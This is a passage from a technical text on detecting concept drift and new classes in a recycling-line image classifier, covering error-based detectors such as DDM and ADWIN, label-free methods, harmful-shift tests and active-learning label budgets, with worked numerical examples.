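The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Individual people working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The models did worse when they had to be consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 92.4% chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each, and Claude Fable 5.2 had a 73.7% chance. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so error rates on ordinary pictures should be lower.

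Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Something partly hidden or overlapping, as objects on a belt often are, was involved in 16% of the failures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with an increase from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions.

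Other tests find larger gaps. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16% of the 2,876 questions about pictures were answered wrongly by all eight of the models first tested, in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) has since added newer models. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, scores 55.9%, well below human performance. Models did particularly badly on spatial reasoning.

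Vision-language models trail people most on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting separate regions in a tangle of shapes. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved only 9 of 85 such problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. The test predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed. Working out which visible pieces belong to the same half-buried carton is a similar task, and a detector has to do it before the object can be identified.

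## Detecting drift from classification errors

An error-based drift detector monitors whether the classifier's predictions were right. Each time a label arrives, the system records a 1 for a wrong prediction and a 0 for a right one, and the detector tests whether the 1s have become more frequent. The detector uses only the predictions and the labels, so it works with any classifier. It can also detect the effect of a new rule that sends black food trays to the residual waste, which a novelty score can't detect because it depends on how an object looks.

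The test has to distinguish a rise in the underlying error rate from chance variation. Even without drift, a classifier with a 10% error rate makes 14 or more mistakes in about one of every eight batches of 100 objects.

### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After i labelled objects, it calculates the share p of wrong predictions and the standard deviation of that share:

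s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

While the stream is stable, p should fall or stay level as the classifier learns, and s shrinks as results accumulate. DDM stores the values of p and s from the point at which their sum was lowest, and compares each new sum with them:

- warning: p + s ≥ p(min) + 2·s(min)
- alarm: p + s ≥ p(min) + 3·s(min)

Suppose a classifier got 100 of its first 1,000 labelled objects wrong, and that p + s is now at its lowest. Since p is 10% and s is 0.95%, the warning level is about 11.9% and the alarm level about 12.85%. If the error rate on new objects then jumps to 30%, p rises slowly because the 1,000 old results still count. After about 104 more labelled objects, p is 11.9% and s is 0.97%, so p + s just reaches the alarm level.

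If labels arrive for 5% of the stream, collecting those 104 labels requires about 2,080 objects, or just over two hours on the recycling line. At 20 checks an hour, it takes more than five hours. In either case, another 2,000 objects pass during a two-hour label delay.

The warning in this example comes after about 49 labels. When the alarm follows, the system trains a new model using only the objects labelled since the warning, which here is about 55 objects, or five or six for each of the ten kinds. If p + s falls again before reaching the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

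Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams in which the rule changed after every 1,000 examples. In one stream, the change reversed every label. A neural network without drift detection finished with an error rate of 48.9%, because its old and new training examples contradicted each other. With DDM, the same network finished at 1.9%. A perceptron, a much simpler model, improved only from 12.6% to 11.5%.

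They also predicted price movements in an Australian electricity market. A decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected was wrong 10.4% of the time on the final day, compared with 18.7% for one trained on all the data. None of the more than 100 other training periods they tried did better.

DDM raised no false alarms on a set of census records in which Gama, Medas and colleagues expected no drift, but *What Changed?* (2026) reports false alarms on unchanging streams at every DDM setting tried. One likely reason is that DDM repeats its test after every label, while its threshold of three standard deviations makes a false alarm unlikely in any single test. DDM also compares each result with the lowest so far, which may be partly due to luck.

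### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and looks for a place to cut it. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. For each possible cut, ADWIN compares the error rate in the older part, which has n₀ results, with the rate in the newer part, which has n₁. If the two rates differ by more than ε, it discards the older results and signals a change:

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

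The designer chooses δ, often 0.002. If the true error rate is constant throughout the window, ADWIN cuts the window at any one step with probability at most δ. If the true error rates on either side of some cut differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN discards the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. Both guarantees assume that the results are independent, which they may not be when 50 identical trays arrive on the belt from one canteen.

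The table shows how many labels each detector would need after the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, if errors arrived at exactly the average rate.

| Labelled objects before the jump | Labels DDM needs | Labels ADWIN needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 104 | 226 |
| 10,000 | 308 | 215 |

DDM detects changes more slowly as its history grows, because a longer history dilutes the new errors. ADWIN can split its window exactly where the error rate changed, so a long history doesn't slow its detection. Common implementations of ADWIN use a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the results, so they usually react a little sooner than shown in the table.

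ADWIN's bound applies to both increases and decreases in error, so ADWIN also cuts its window when a classifier improves. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that only a rise in errors should trigger an alarm.

### Abrupt and gradual drift

Gradual drift gives both detectors a weaker signal. If the error rate climbs from 10% to 30% over several thousand labelled objects, DDM includes the early part of the rise in its average, and ADWIN has no single, clear change point to detect.

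EDDM, a 2006 variant of DDM, tries to detect slow changes earlier by measuring the distance between errors. At a 10% error rate, errors are ten objects apart on average. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance and raises an alarm when the total falls below 90% of its highest value so far. Because the average and the standard deviation shrink together, a fall in the average from ten objects to nine is enough, even though the error rate is then only 11.1%. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) recommends EDDM over DDM for changes at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones, but warns that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms.

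CUSUM, a much older test from industrial quality control, keeps a running total. It adds 1 for each error, subtracts a fixed allowance for every object and never lets the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.2, the total stays near zero at a 10% error rate. At a 30% error rate, it rises by about 0.1 per object, so it reaches an alarm level of 10 after roughly 100 objects. The designer has to choose the allowance and the alarm level beforehand.

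Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, using default settings, and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The results in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* partly agree. Across four kinds of abrupt drift, 16% to 31% of ADWIN's alarms were correct, compared with 3% to 10% for gradual drift. But on three synthetic streams, ADWIN and DDM both had higher F1 scores, which combine missed drifts and false alarms, when the drift was gradual. ADWIN scored higher than DDM in four of those six comparisons and tied in one.

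The classifier also affects the result. Iovine and colleagues ran the detectors on one gradually drifting stream with three classifiers. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, and the adaptive version also replaces branches that become inaccurate.

| Classifier | Drifts missed, ADWIN | Drifts missed, DDM | Objects between false alarms, ADWIN | Objects between false alarms, DDM |
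|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 40% | 70% | 9,728 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | 20% | 40% | 6,846 | 1,408 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 30% | 80% | 4,365 | 23,130 |

ADWIN missed fewer drifts with all three classifiers, but it raised false alarms much more often with two of them. All the miss rates are multiples of 10%, so the stream may have contained only ten drifts, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

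### Late and missing labels

All of these figures are for labels that arrive immediately. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues tested the effect of late labels. They generated a stream of 100,000 objects with abrupt drifts after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 objects, and classified it with ten models, using ADWIN to decide when to reset each one. Most detections came right after the drifts when labels were immediate, and about 10,000 objects later when labels were delayed by 10,000 objects.

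Accuracy stayed below 50% for longer after each drift. The task had two equally common classes, so the models were doing worse than guessing, because they were still applying the old rule. On the recycling line, sorting 10,000 objects takes ten hours.

Alencar, Cassales and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (2026). In a first demonstration with ADWIN and a Hoeffding tree, late labels cut accuracy from 81.1% to 66.3%. They then tested 15 detectors on seven kinds of synthetic stream, each with 100,000 objects and four drifts, and repeated every test 30 times. Labels arrived 1,000 to 10,000 objects late in some tests, while in others 95% to 99% never arrived.

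The table covers the hardest settings with abrupt drift. It adds up the median results for the seven streams, which contained 28 drifts in total.

| Detector | Drifts found, labels 10,000 late | Alarms raised, labels 10,000 late | Drifts found, 99% of labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 21.5 | 38 | 12.5 |
| RDDM, with DDM's thresholds | 24 | 25.5 | 13 |
| ADWIN | 22 | 38 | 10 |
| EDDM | 19 | 104 | 20 |
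| ECDD | 28 | 850 | 18 |
| Wilcoxon test | 28 | 16,100 | 28 |

Alencar and colleagues conclude that reliable detection with late or missing labels is still an open problem, and they don't rank the detectors. For late labels, RDDM, a later version of DDM, looks best on these totals because it found slightly more drifts than DDM or ADWIN and raised hardly any false alarms. ECDD, which gives recent errors more weight, found every drift but raised about 30 alarms per drift. The Wilcoxon test compared windows of ten results at a 5% significance level. Repeating such a test over 100,000 objects produces thousands of false alarms, and some will fall near real drifts.

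Waiting for labels, which arrived 10,000 objects late, accounted for nearly all of the detection time in the easiest cases. On a stream where each drift reversed the correct labels, ADWIN raised its alarms 10,032 objects after the change and DDM after 10,074, so they needed only about 32 and 74 labels from after the change. The detection times that Alencar and colleagues report for the noisier detectors are less informative. The Wilcoxon test's average was 0.04 objects, which can't be a real detection time given the label delay. False alarms probably pulled the average down.

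Missing labels hurt DDM and ADWIN more than late labels do. When 99% of labels were missing, only about 200 arrived between drifts, and DDM found 12.5 of the 28 drifts instead of 21.5. Alencar and colleagues also criticise DDM for false alarms in this setting, where it raised 378.5 on the stream with reversed labels. These cannot all be separate alarms, because the stream had about 1,000 labels and DDM needed at least 30 before each alarm, which allows at most 33. The software may have counted each alarm again for every object until the next label arrived, about 100 objects later on average. If so, four correct alarms would be recorded as roughly 400.

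### Why an alarm gives no cause

When DDM raises an alarm at the recycling plant, the black-tray rule may have changed, dust may have covered the lens, compostable cups may have arrived, or a new employee may be labelling cartons incorrectly. All of these produce more 1s in the error sequence, which is the detector's only input, so the alarm can't identify the cause. *What Changed?* tested this with a stream in which only the inputs changed. Even error-based detectors calibrated to raise no false alarms on unchanging streams raised an alarm, just as they would for real drift.

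The right response depends on the cause. Discarding old examples makes sense for the trays, whose stored labels are now wrong, but the lens only needs cleaning. The cups need a new class, and the new staff member needs instructions. DDM's automatic retraining would be a poor response to the new staff member's errors, because it would discard the correct old labels and train on the incorrect new ones. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers working on drift detectors mostly assume that an alarm should trigger retraining, and judge detectors by their speed and false alarms instead of by whether the response helped.

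When only the inputs have changed, which is called virtual drift, the best response still depends on the model. According to *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), nearest-neighbour models and decision trees can keep their old training examples after virtual drift. Support vector machines and linear regression may have to drop them, because a single boundary or line may not fit both the old and new inputs well.

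Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues describe more cautious responses, such as alerting a person, requesting more labels, or training a replacement model that a person must approve. They warn that a model retrained automatically on a few recent examples may be unstable and treat under-represented groups unfairly. On the belt, a model might be trained on 55 objects that include no food trays.

### When a detector stays silent

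Error-based detectors miss drift that doesn't change the error rate, such as when matte cans replace glossy ones and the classifier still recognises them. Khan and Sadaoui list this as a weakness, while Bayram and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring harmless changes. Missing a change becomes a problem if it is an early sign of a larger one. Detectors that need no labels might catch these early changes.

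A detector can also miss drift because the classifier keeps learning. When the error rate starts to rise, the classifier trains on the new labels, which lowers the error rate before it reaches the alarm level. This may explain why DDM missed 40% of drifts with the ordinary Hoeffding tree but 80% with the adaptive one. A missed drift is harmless if the classifier has fully recovered, but a partial recovery can leave accuracy lower than before.

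Failure on a rare class is more serious because it barely changes the overall error rate. If food trays make up 1% of the stream and accuracy on them falls from 90% to zero, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%. This is below the 12.85% alarm level from the earlier example, so DDM would probably not raise an alarm however long the failure lasted. ADWIN would need about 256,000 labels from before the change and as many from after it, by the bound given above.

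Bayram and colleagues list a version of DDM designed for imbalanced classes, and the plant could also run a separate detector for each class. But with 20 random checks an hour, staff would label one food tray every five hours on average. A separate DDM for trays needs 30 results before it can raise an alarm, and collecting them would take about six days.

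## Detecting drift without labels and telling it from a new class

Labels are slow to collect, but pictures arrive at 1,000 an hour and cost nothing, so label-free detectors use only the pictures and the classifier's outputs. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates the saving with Twitter, which then carried about 500 million tweets a day. Paying people to check 0.5% of them for hate speech would cost $50,000 a day.

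### Comparing old and recent inputs

The most direct method keeps a sample of old inputs and measures how much recent ones differ from it. The Hellinger distance does this with histograms. If pᵢ is the share of old objects in bin i and qᵢ is the share of recent ones, then

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ))

The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap. Suppose 50% of the objects on the belt are dull, 10% are satin and 40% are glossy. A drinks company switches to matte cans, and the shares become 50%, 40% and 10%. The sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the distance is √0.1, or about 0.32. A detector raises an alarm if this distance is much larger than usual for two batches from a stable period.

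Separate histograms for each feature miss changes in how the features combine. A joint histogram would catch them, but ten features with ten bins each need ten billion bins. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids bins by averaging the similarity k between pairs of objects:

MMD² = average k(old, old) − 2 · average k(old, recent) + average k(recent, recent)

If the average similarity is 0.80 between old objects, 0.76 between recent ones, and 0.70 between an old and a recent one, then MMD² is 0.80 + 0.76 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.16. Without drift, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. To test whether 0.16 could be due to chance, the system can mix the old and recent objects, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate MMD².

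Both distances respond to any change in the inputs, even a harmless one. If a carton maker changes its ink and the classifier relies on gloss, the pictures change but the predictions stay correct. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, such detectors raise many false alarms because they ignore the classifier.

### Inputs near the boundary

Their own method, MD3, monitors the share of inputs that fall where the classifier is uncertain:

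margin density = objects in the uncertain region / all objects

Suppose a classifier separates cans from cartons at a gloss of 0.5 and is uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6. Normally 50 of 1,000 objects fall in that region, a margin density of 5%. If 60 cans then turn matte, with a gloss of 0.45, the density rises to 11%. The carton maker's new ink would leave the density at 5%.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on six datasets with drift they had added and on four cybersecurity datasets. It raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that compare features, and performed about as well as a detector that had every label. But it depends on drifting objects landing near the classifier's boundary. This classifier could not distinguish matte cans with a gloss of 0.2 from ordinary cartons, so it would mislabel them with high confidence and the margin density would not rise. Another common signal, the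 average of each object's highest class probability, has the same weakness.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence to estimate the accuracy itself. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled held-out objects, choose a threshold t so that the share with confidence below t equals the share classified wrongly.
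2. On new objects, estimated accuracy = share with confidence of at least t.

If the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 held-out objects wrong, t is the confidence value below which 80 of them fall, say 0.62. If 150 of the next 1,000 unlabelled objects fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate is correct if the classifier gets 150 of those 1,000 objects wrong, even if they are not the same 150 that fall below 0.62.

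The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The alternative in the second column uses average confidence as the accuracy estimate. "New subtypes" are kinds of object absent from the training data that still belong to a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog.

| Test data | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 2.2 |
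| Satellite pictures from other years and regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 20.1 |

An accuracy estimate that is off by 2 or 3 points is still useful on a sorting line, but one that is off by 20 is not. Unseen classes can also inflate the estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 objects are compostable cups, an unseen class, and 70 of them score above the confidence threshold. ATC counts those 70 as correct, so it estimates 89.8% accuracy when the true accuracy is 82.8%.

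Garg and colleagues prove that every such method depends on an assumption about the change. Suppose a stream is half cartons and half yoghurt pots, and that 90% of cartons and 30% of pots are white. A classifier that labels every white object "carton" and every other object "pot" is right 80% of the time, and 60% of the objects are white. Then the white share rises to 84%. Two different changes could cause this, and the unlabelled stream would look the same after either one. If cartons have become more common but the share of each product that is white hasn't changed, accuracy is now 88%. If white objects have become more common but 75% of them are still cartons, and the proportion of pots among the other objects hasn't changed, accuracy is 77%.

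### When the right label changes and the picture does not

The black-tray rule leaves the pictures unchanged, so the Hellinger distance, the MMD, the margin density and ATC's accuracy estimate, which are all calculated from the pictures, don't change either. If black trays are 3% of the stream and the classifier used to get 90% of them right, accuracy falls by 2.7 points while ATC's estimate stays at 92%.

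No test on the inputs can detect drift that leaves their distribution unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic calculated from the inputs then keeps its distribution too. In its experiments with this kind of drift, every label-free measure showed exactly zero change. Fraudsters can deliberately cause drift that comes close to this case. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change their methods while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

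Labels remove this barrier, but a detector that uses them only to calculate the model's errors can still miss real drift. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) summarises results by Hinder and colleagues showing that, under broad conditions, some tests can detect any change in the inputs given enough data, but no test based only on the model's loss can detect every real drift.

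A few labels may be enough in practice if they are spread well across the inputs. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) group recent inputs into clusters and have experts label at most about 1% of them, sampled from across the clusters. They extend those labels to similar inputs, train a second "inspector" model on them, and raise an alarm when its predictions differ from the deployed classifier's more often than before. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, this improved precision by 57.1% over an earlier method while using 99% fewer labels. If black trays formed their own cluster, experts would label a few of them, and the inspector could learn the new rule.

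The change to the tray rule itself is easier for the plant to handle, because its manager hears about it from the buyer and can enter it.

### Alarms only for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance that the user chooses. Their test raises an alarm when

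lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

Suppose the original error rate was 8%, with an upper bound of 9%, and the tolerance is 2 points. The test then raises an alarm only if the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 11%. An observed rate of 15% does not trigger an alarm until there are enough labels to raise the lower bound that far. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however long the test runs.

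This test needs true labels for at least some objects, though the labels may arrive late. The labelled objects must also be representative, because labelling mostly doubtful ones could set off a false alarm.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the new labels with a second model that predicts where the classifier will make mistakes. The method trains and calibrates this error estimator on old labelled data, then monitors the share of new inputs it rates as risky. Suppose the estimator rated 10 of every 100 old objects as risky, and the classifier was wrong on 8 of those and right on 2. If the estimator now rates 16 of every 100 as risky, and the classifier is still right on at most 2 of those, then it is wrong on at least 14 of every 100 objects. The actual test also subtracts a margin for chance.

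The guarantee against false alarms depends on that 2% not rising. If dented cans become common and the estimator wrongly classifies them as risky, the test can raise an alarm even though accuracy hasn't changed. The test can also miss a harmful change. For example, after the tray rule changes, the estimator still classifies black trays as safe because they were safe in its training data.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method with income predictions from US census data. They trained a model on each state's data from 2014 and applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false. On artificial changes to four other datasets, the main method detected 83%, with 11% false alarms. The plant could probably trust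 an alarm from such a detector, but could not assume that no alarm means no harmful change.

### Drift, a new class or a faulty camera

After an alarm, plant staff still have to find out what caused it. Novelty scores, groups of flagged objects and the number of objects assigned to each class all provide clues.

| Sign | Cans turn matte | Compostable cups arrive | The lamp starts to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
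| Novelty scores | Rise for cans | High for the cups, unchanged for other objects | Rise in most classes at once |
| Flagged objects | One compact group, probably near the old cans | One compact group, possibly further from every known class | Many groups, spread over the known classes |
| Class counts | Fewer "cans", more of whatever matte cans resemble | More "clear plastic cups", other counts unchanged | Several counts change at the same time |

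These signs often overlap. The matte cans may differ more from their old appearance than the new cups do from plastic ones. If cafés replace their plastic cups with compostable ones, the number of objects labelled "clear plastic cups" stays level. A scratch over one side of the lens affects only some objects in each class, as a gradual change in packaging would. The tray rule produces none of these signs.

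The camera is the easiest cause to check. Staff could pass the same ten objects under it every morning and compare their novelty scores with those from the day before. If the scores rise, the cause is the camera or the lighting, because the objects are the same.

*Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks* (Shang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) separates drift from a new class by removing the most unusual objects. For each predicted class, the method measures how far the network's internal features lie from a fixed reference point, chosen so that objects from a new class tend to be further away. It compares these distances between old and new inputs twice, once with all the objects and once without the furthest ones, such as the top 20%. It reports a new class if the difference disappears in the second comparison, and drift if the difference remains.

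Suppose 150 of 1,000 objects labelled "clear plastic cup" are compostable. If those 150 were the most distant, removing the furthest 20% would remove them all, and the remaining objects would match the old data. But if 15% of cans are matte while shops sell off the old stock, removing the furthest 20% could remove the matte cans too, and the method would report a new class. Shang and colleagues found that the best percentage to remove was slightly more than the share of new-class objects, which a plant wouldn't know in advance. Their example of drift was blurred photographs, so a camera that slipped out of focus would count as drift in the waste.

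### An autoencoder for both tasks

In May 2026, Komorniczak published OWADD, which detects drift and recognises objects from new classes without labels. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The reconstruction is usually worse for inputs unlike the training data, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score.

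OWADD trains an autoencoder on the first 200 objects, copies it, and uses the original to detect drift. It stores 1,000 of the original's reconstruction errors as a reference. For each new batch of 200 objects, it runs 15 statistical tests, each comparing 30 random errors from the batch with 30 from the reference. If at least five tests find significantly larger errors in the new batch, OWADD raises an alarm, trains the original on that batch and empties the reference. Refilling the reference takes 1,000 objects, or an hour on the recycling line, and OWADD can't detect another drift during that time.

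To recognise new classes, the copy learns which reconstruction errors were common in the first batch and marks an object as unknown if its error was rare there. The copy doesn't train again until someone confirms a new class.

Komorniczak tested OWADD on 1,950 synthetic streams of 40,000 objects. In the drift tests, three to seven new classes appeared, making up 5% to 30% of a batch, along with up to four sudden drifts in the known classes. New classes were harder to detect than drifts for all the detectors, especially when the new classes were rare. Compared with six other label-free detectors, OWADD came closest to raising the right number of alarms, though its difference from MD3 was not statistically significant. With seven well-separated new classes, the nearest alarm was on average about 740 objects from each change, rising to about 2,350 with poorly separated classes.

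The separate tests of new-class recognition used streams where 20% of the objects belonged to new classes. Balanced accuracy averages the share of known objects recognised as known and the share of new objects recognised as new. The table covers the same streams as the earlier comparison of ECSMiner and MINAS, with five new classes.

| Separation | OWADD, missed-new | OWADD, false-new | Balanced accuracy, OWADD | Balanced accuracy, ECSMiner | Balanced accuracy, MINAS |
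|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.9% | 19.2% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 51.3% |
| Medium | 27.4% | 17.7% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 64.9% |
| High | 7.9% | 15.7% | 88.2% | 84.1% | 88.5% |

OWADD ranked first on balanced accuracy across all the streams, though its lead over ECSMiner was not statistically significant. OWADD's false-new rate would still be a problem on a belt. If 1% of objects belonged to new classes, only about 6% of the objects it marked as unknown would be new, even with well-separated classes.

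OWADD's drift alarm also can't tell a new class from drift in the known classes, because it treats both as drift. The list of unknown objects might separate them, but the recognition tests didn't check this, since their streams contained no drift in the known classes. OWADD might mark matte cans as unknown, because they would probably have large reconstruction errors in a copy trained only on glossy ones.

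### Asking a person what changed

The user may already know why the data changed. *Human-Machine Alignment for Context Recognition in the Wild* (Bontempelli, 2024) gives the example of a phone that mutes notifications while its owner drives to work. One week her route changes, and the phone can't tell from its data whether the cause is roadworks or a switch to the bus, so it asks her.

*Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for classifiers whose classes form a hierarchy, as when "black food tray" belongs to "recyclable plastic". The paper uses the term knowledge drift for changes that can affect the hierarchy as well as the data. A class can appear or disappear, and it can join or leave a broader class. For example, the tray rule moves "black food tray" from "recyclable plastic" to "residual waste".

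Their method, TRCKD, keeps older and recent examples of each class and compares them using the MMD. Because the comparison includes the labels, it can detect a change like the tray rule, but it needs labelled examples. When the difference is large enough, TRCKD shows the user which classes seem to have changed, with a few examples if needed. The user corrects this list and edits the hierarchy.

TRCKD handles its stored examples differently depending on which change it detects. If a class now looks different, TRCKD discards that class's old examples. If black trays have moved to residual waste, it keeps their examples and moves them to that broad class. A system that treated every alarm as ordinary drift would discard those examples and have to learn the trays again.

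Bontempelli and colleagues tested TRCKD on artificial objects, handwritten characters and newsgroup posts, with four different changes in a row. They measured F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels. TRCKD's advantage over methods that don't ask the user was largest when the hierarchy changed, at up to 10 points on the artificial objects and 5 on the characters. It asked the user an average of only about 1.5 times per run. When the researchers gave the methods the exact time of each change, knowing its kind helped most for changes to the hierarchy and made little difference when only a class's data changed.

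The user in these tests was a program that always answered correctly. A plant manager would know about a new sorting rule but might not have heard that a drinks company had changed its cans, so the example pictures could matter more there. How well asking works also depends on the detector. In some tests on handwritten characters, TRCKD detected the change too late for the answer to help. With a more sensitive statistical test, it reported three to four times as many changes, many of them false, and Bontempelli and colleagues expected so many questions to make users lose interest.

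## Choosing which inputs a human should label

The plant's staff can check 20 of the 1,000 objects that pass each hour, so they need a rule for choosing which 20. Researchers who study wildlife with automatic cameras also have more pictures than they can label. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, estimate that one trained expert would need about 200 working days to label a million pictures, and a million objects pass along the recycling line in six weeks.

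In active learning, the model chooses which inputs people label. In the stream-based form, the system decides about each object as it arrives. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) describes the dilemma that using a query now may leave none for a more informative input later, but an input passed over can't be queried again. The plant could store a photograph and label it later, but staff may need to handle a cup to find out what it is made of.

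### Rules for picking objects

Random selection gives every object the same 2% chance of being labeled, so the labels are an unbiased sample of the stream. At 92% accuracy, however, about 18 of the 20 hourly checks only confirm a correct prediction.

Uncertainty sampling selects objects for labelling when their highest class probability is below a threshold, such as 0.6. A fixed threshold works badly when the images or the model change. If a dimmer lamp pushes 200 objects an hour below 0.6, the 20 checks are used up in six minutes. If the model grows more confident, there may be no objects to check at all. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) therefore adjusts the threshold. While budget remains, the threshold falls slightly after each object selected, for example by 1%, and rises by the same percentage after each object not selected.

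Even with an adjustable threshold, the system mainly selects objects with low-confidence predictions for labelling, and Zliobaite and colleagues warn that it can miss changes among the others. Suppose the classifier gives black food trays a probability of 0.95 for their usual class. When the buyer stops accepting them, that label becomes wrong, but the probability stays at 0.95 because the trays look the same. The system never sends a black tray to a human for labelling, so an error-based drift detector receives no errors, and the model gets no example that could correct it.

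Adding randomness fixes this, but leaves fewer checks for the most uncertain objects. One version multiplies the threshold by a random number close to 1 for each object. With a threshold of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for the multiplier, an object with a confidence of 0.5 has a 75% chance of being checked, and a black tray at 0.95 has a 1% chance. Another version splits the stream and chooses objects at random from one part and by uncertainty from the other. If trays are 3% of the stream and half of the 20 hourly checks are random, staff will see a black tray about every three hours and twenty minutes. Zliobaite and colleagues found in experiments that their strategies reacted well to changes anywhere among the inputs.

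The random checks also give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, which checks on doubtful objects do not. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviews 164 studies and recommends separate label budgets for training and validation. An evaluator can instead correct the bias by giving more weight to objects that were unlikely to be selected, but a tray with a 1% chance of selection would then count as 100 objects, and a few such trays could dominate the estimate.

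Uncertainty sampling usually saves labels, though less reliably than the best results suggest. Across the seven studies where McEwen and colleagues could compare active learning with random choice, active learning cut the number of labels needed by 64% on average. But in one comparison of seven selection rules on sound recordings, margin sampling, which picks inputs whose top two classes are nearly tied, never beat random choice. Very large savings can also occur because a collection is full of near-identical pictures, in which case a small random sample would do well too.

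Near-duplicates also waste labels. If 50 identical trays arrive from one canteen and the model is unsure of them all, uncertainty sampling may use all of that hour's labels on them. McEwen and colleagues found the largest gains from rules that combine uncertainty with variety. The plant could check a few flagged objects from each group of similar ones. In the earlier example, 575 flagged objects formed 51 groups, including one of 80 compostable cups. If staff could check only 60 of these objects, choosing at random would miss about a third of the groups, while checking one object per group would cover them all with 51 checks. A second or third check in a group would show whether it is mixed. The plant would still need random checks, because black trays never reach the flagged buffer.

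### When a label is worth its cost

If p is the probability that the predicted class is wrong, the simplest rule compares two costs:

ask if p × cost of an error > cost of a label

If a human label costs 1 and an error costs 10, the system should ask for a label whenever p, the probability that its guess is wrong, is above 10%. When the most likely class for a can has a probability of 0.95, guessing has an expected cost of 0.5, so the system guesses. For a white scrap whose most likely class has a probability of 0.67, the expected cost is 3.3, so it asks.

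A limited budget raises the effective cost of a label. Suppose 150 objects an hour have a probability of error, p, above 10%, but staff can label only 20. They should label the 20 with the highest p. If the twentieth has a p of 40% and a wrong guess costs 10, a label effectively costs 4. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the classifier identifies a compostable cup as plastic with a probability of 0.94, the calculated cost of guessing is 0.6, but the actual cost is 10.

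On the belt, a label may also arrive after the air jet has fired, too late to save that object. Its value then lies in better predictions later, which the simple rule leaves out:

ask if p × cost of an error + expected later savings > cost of a label

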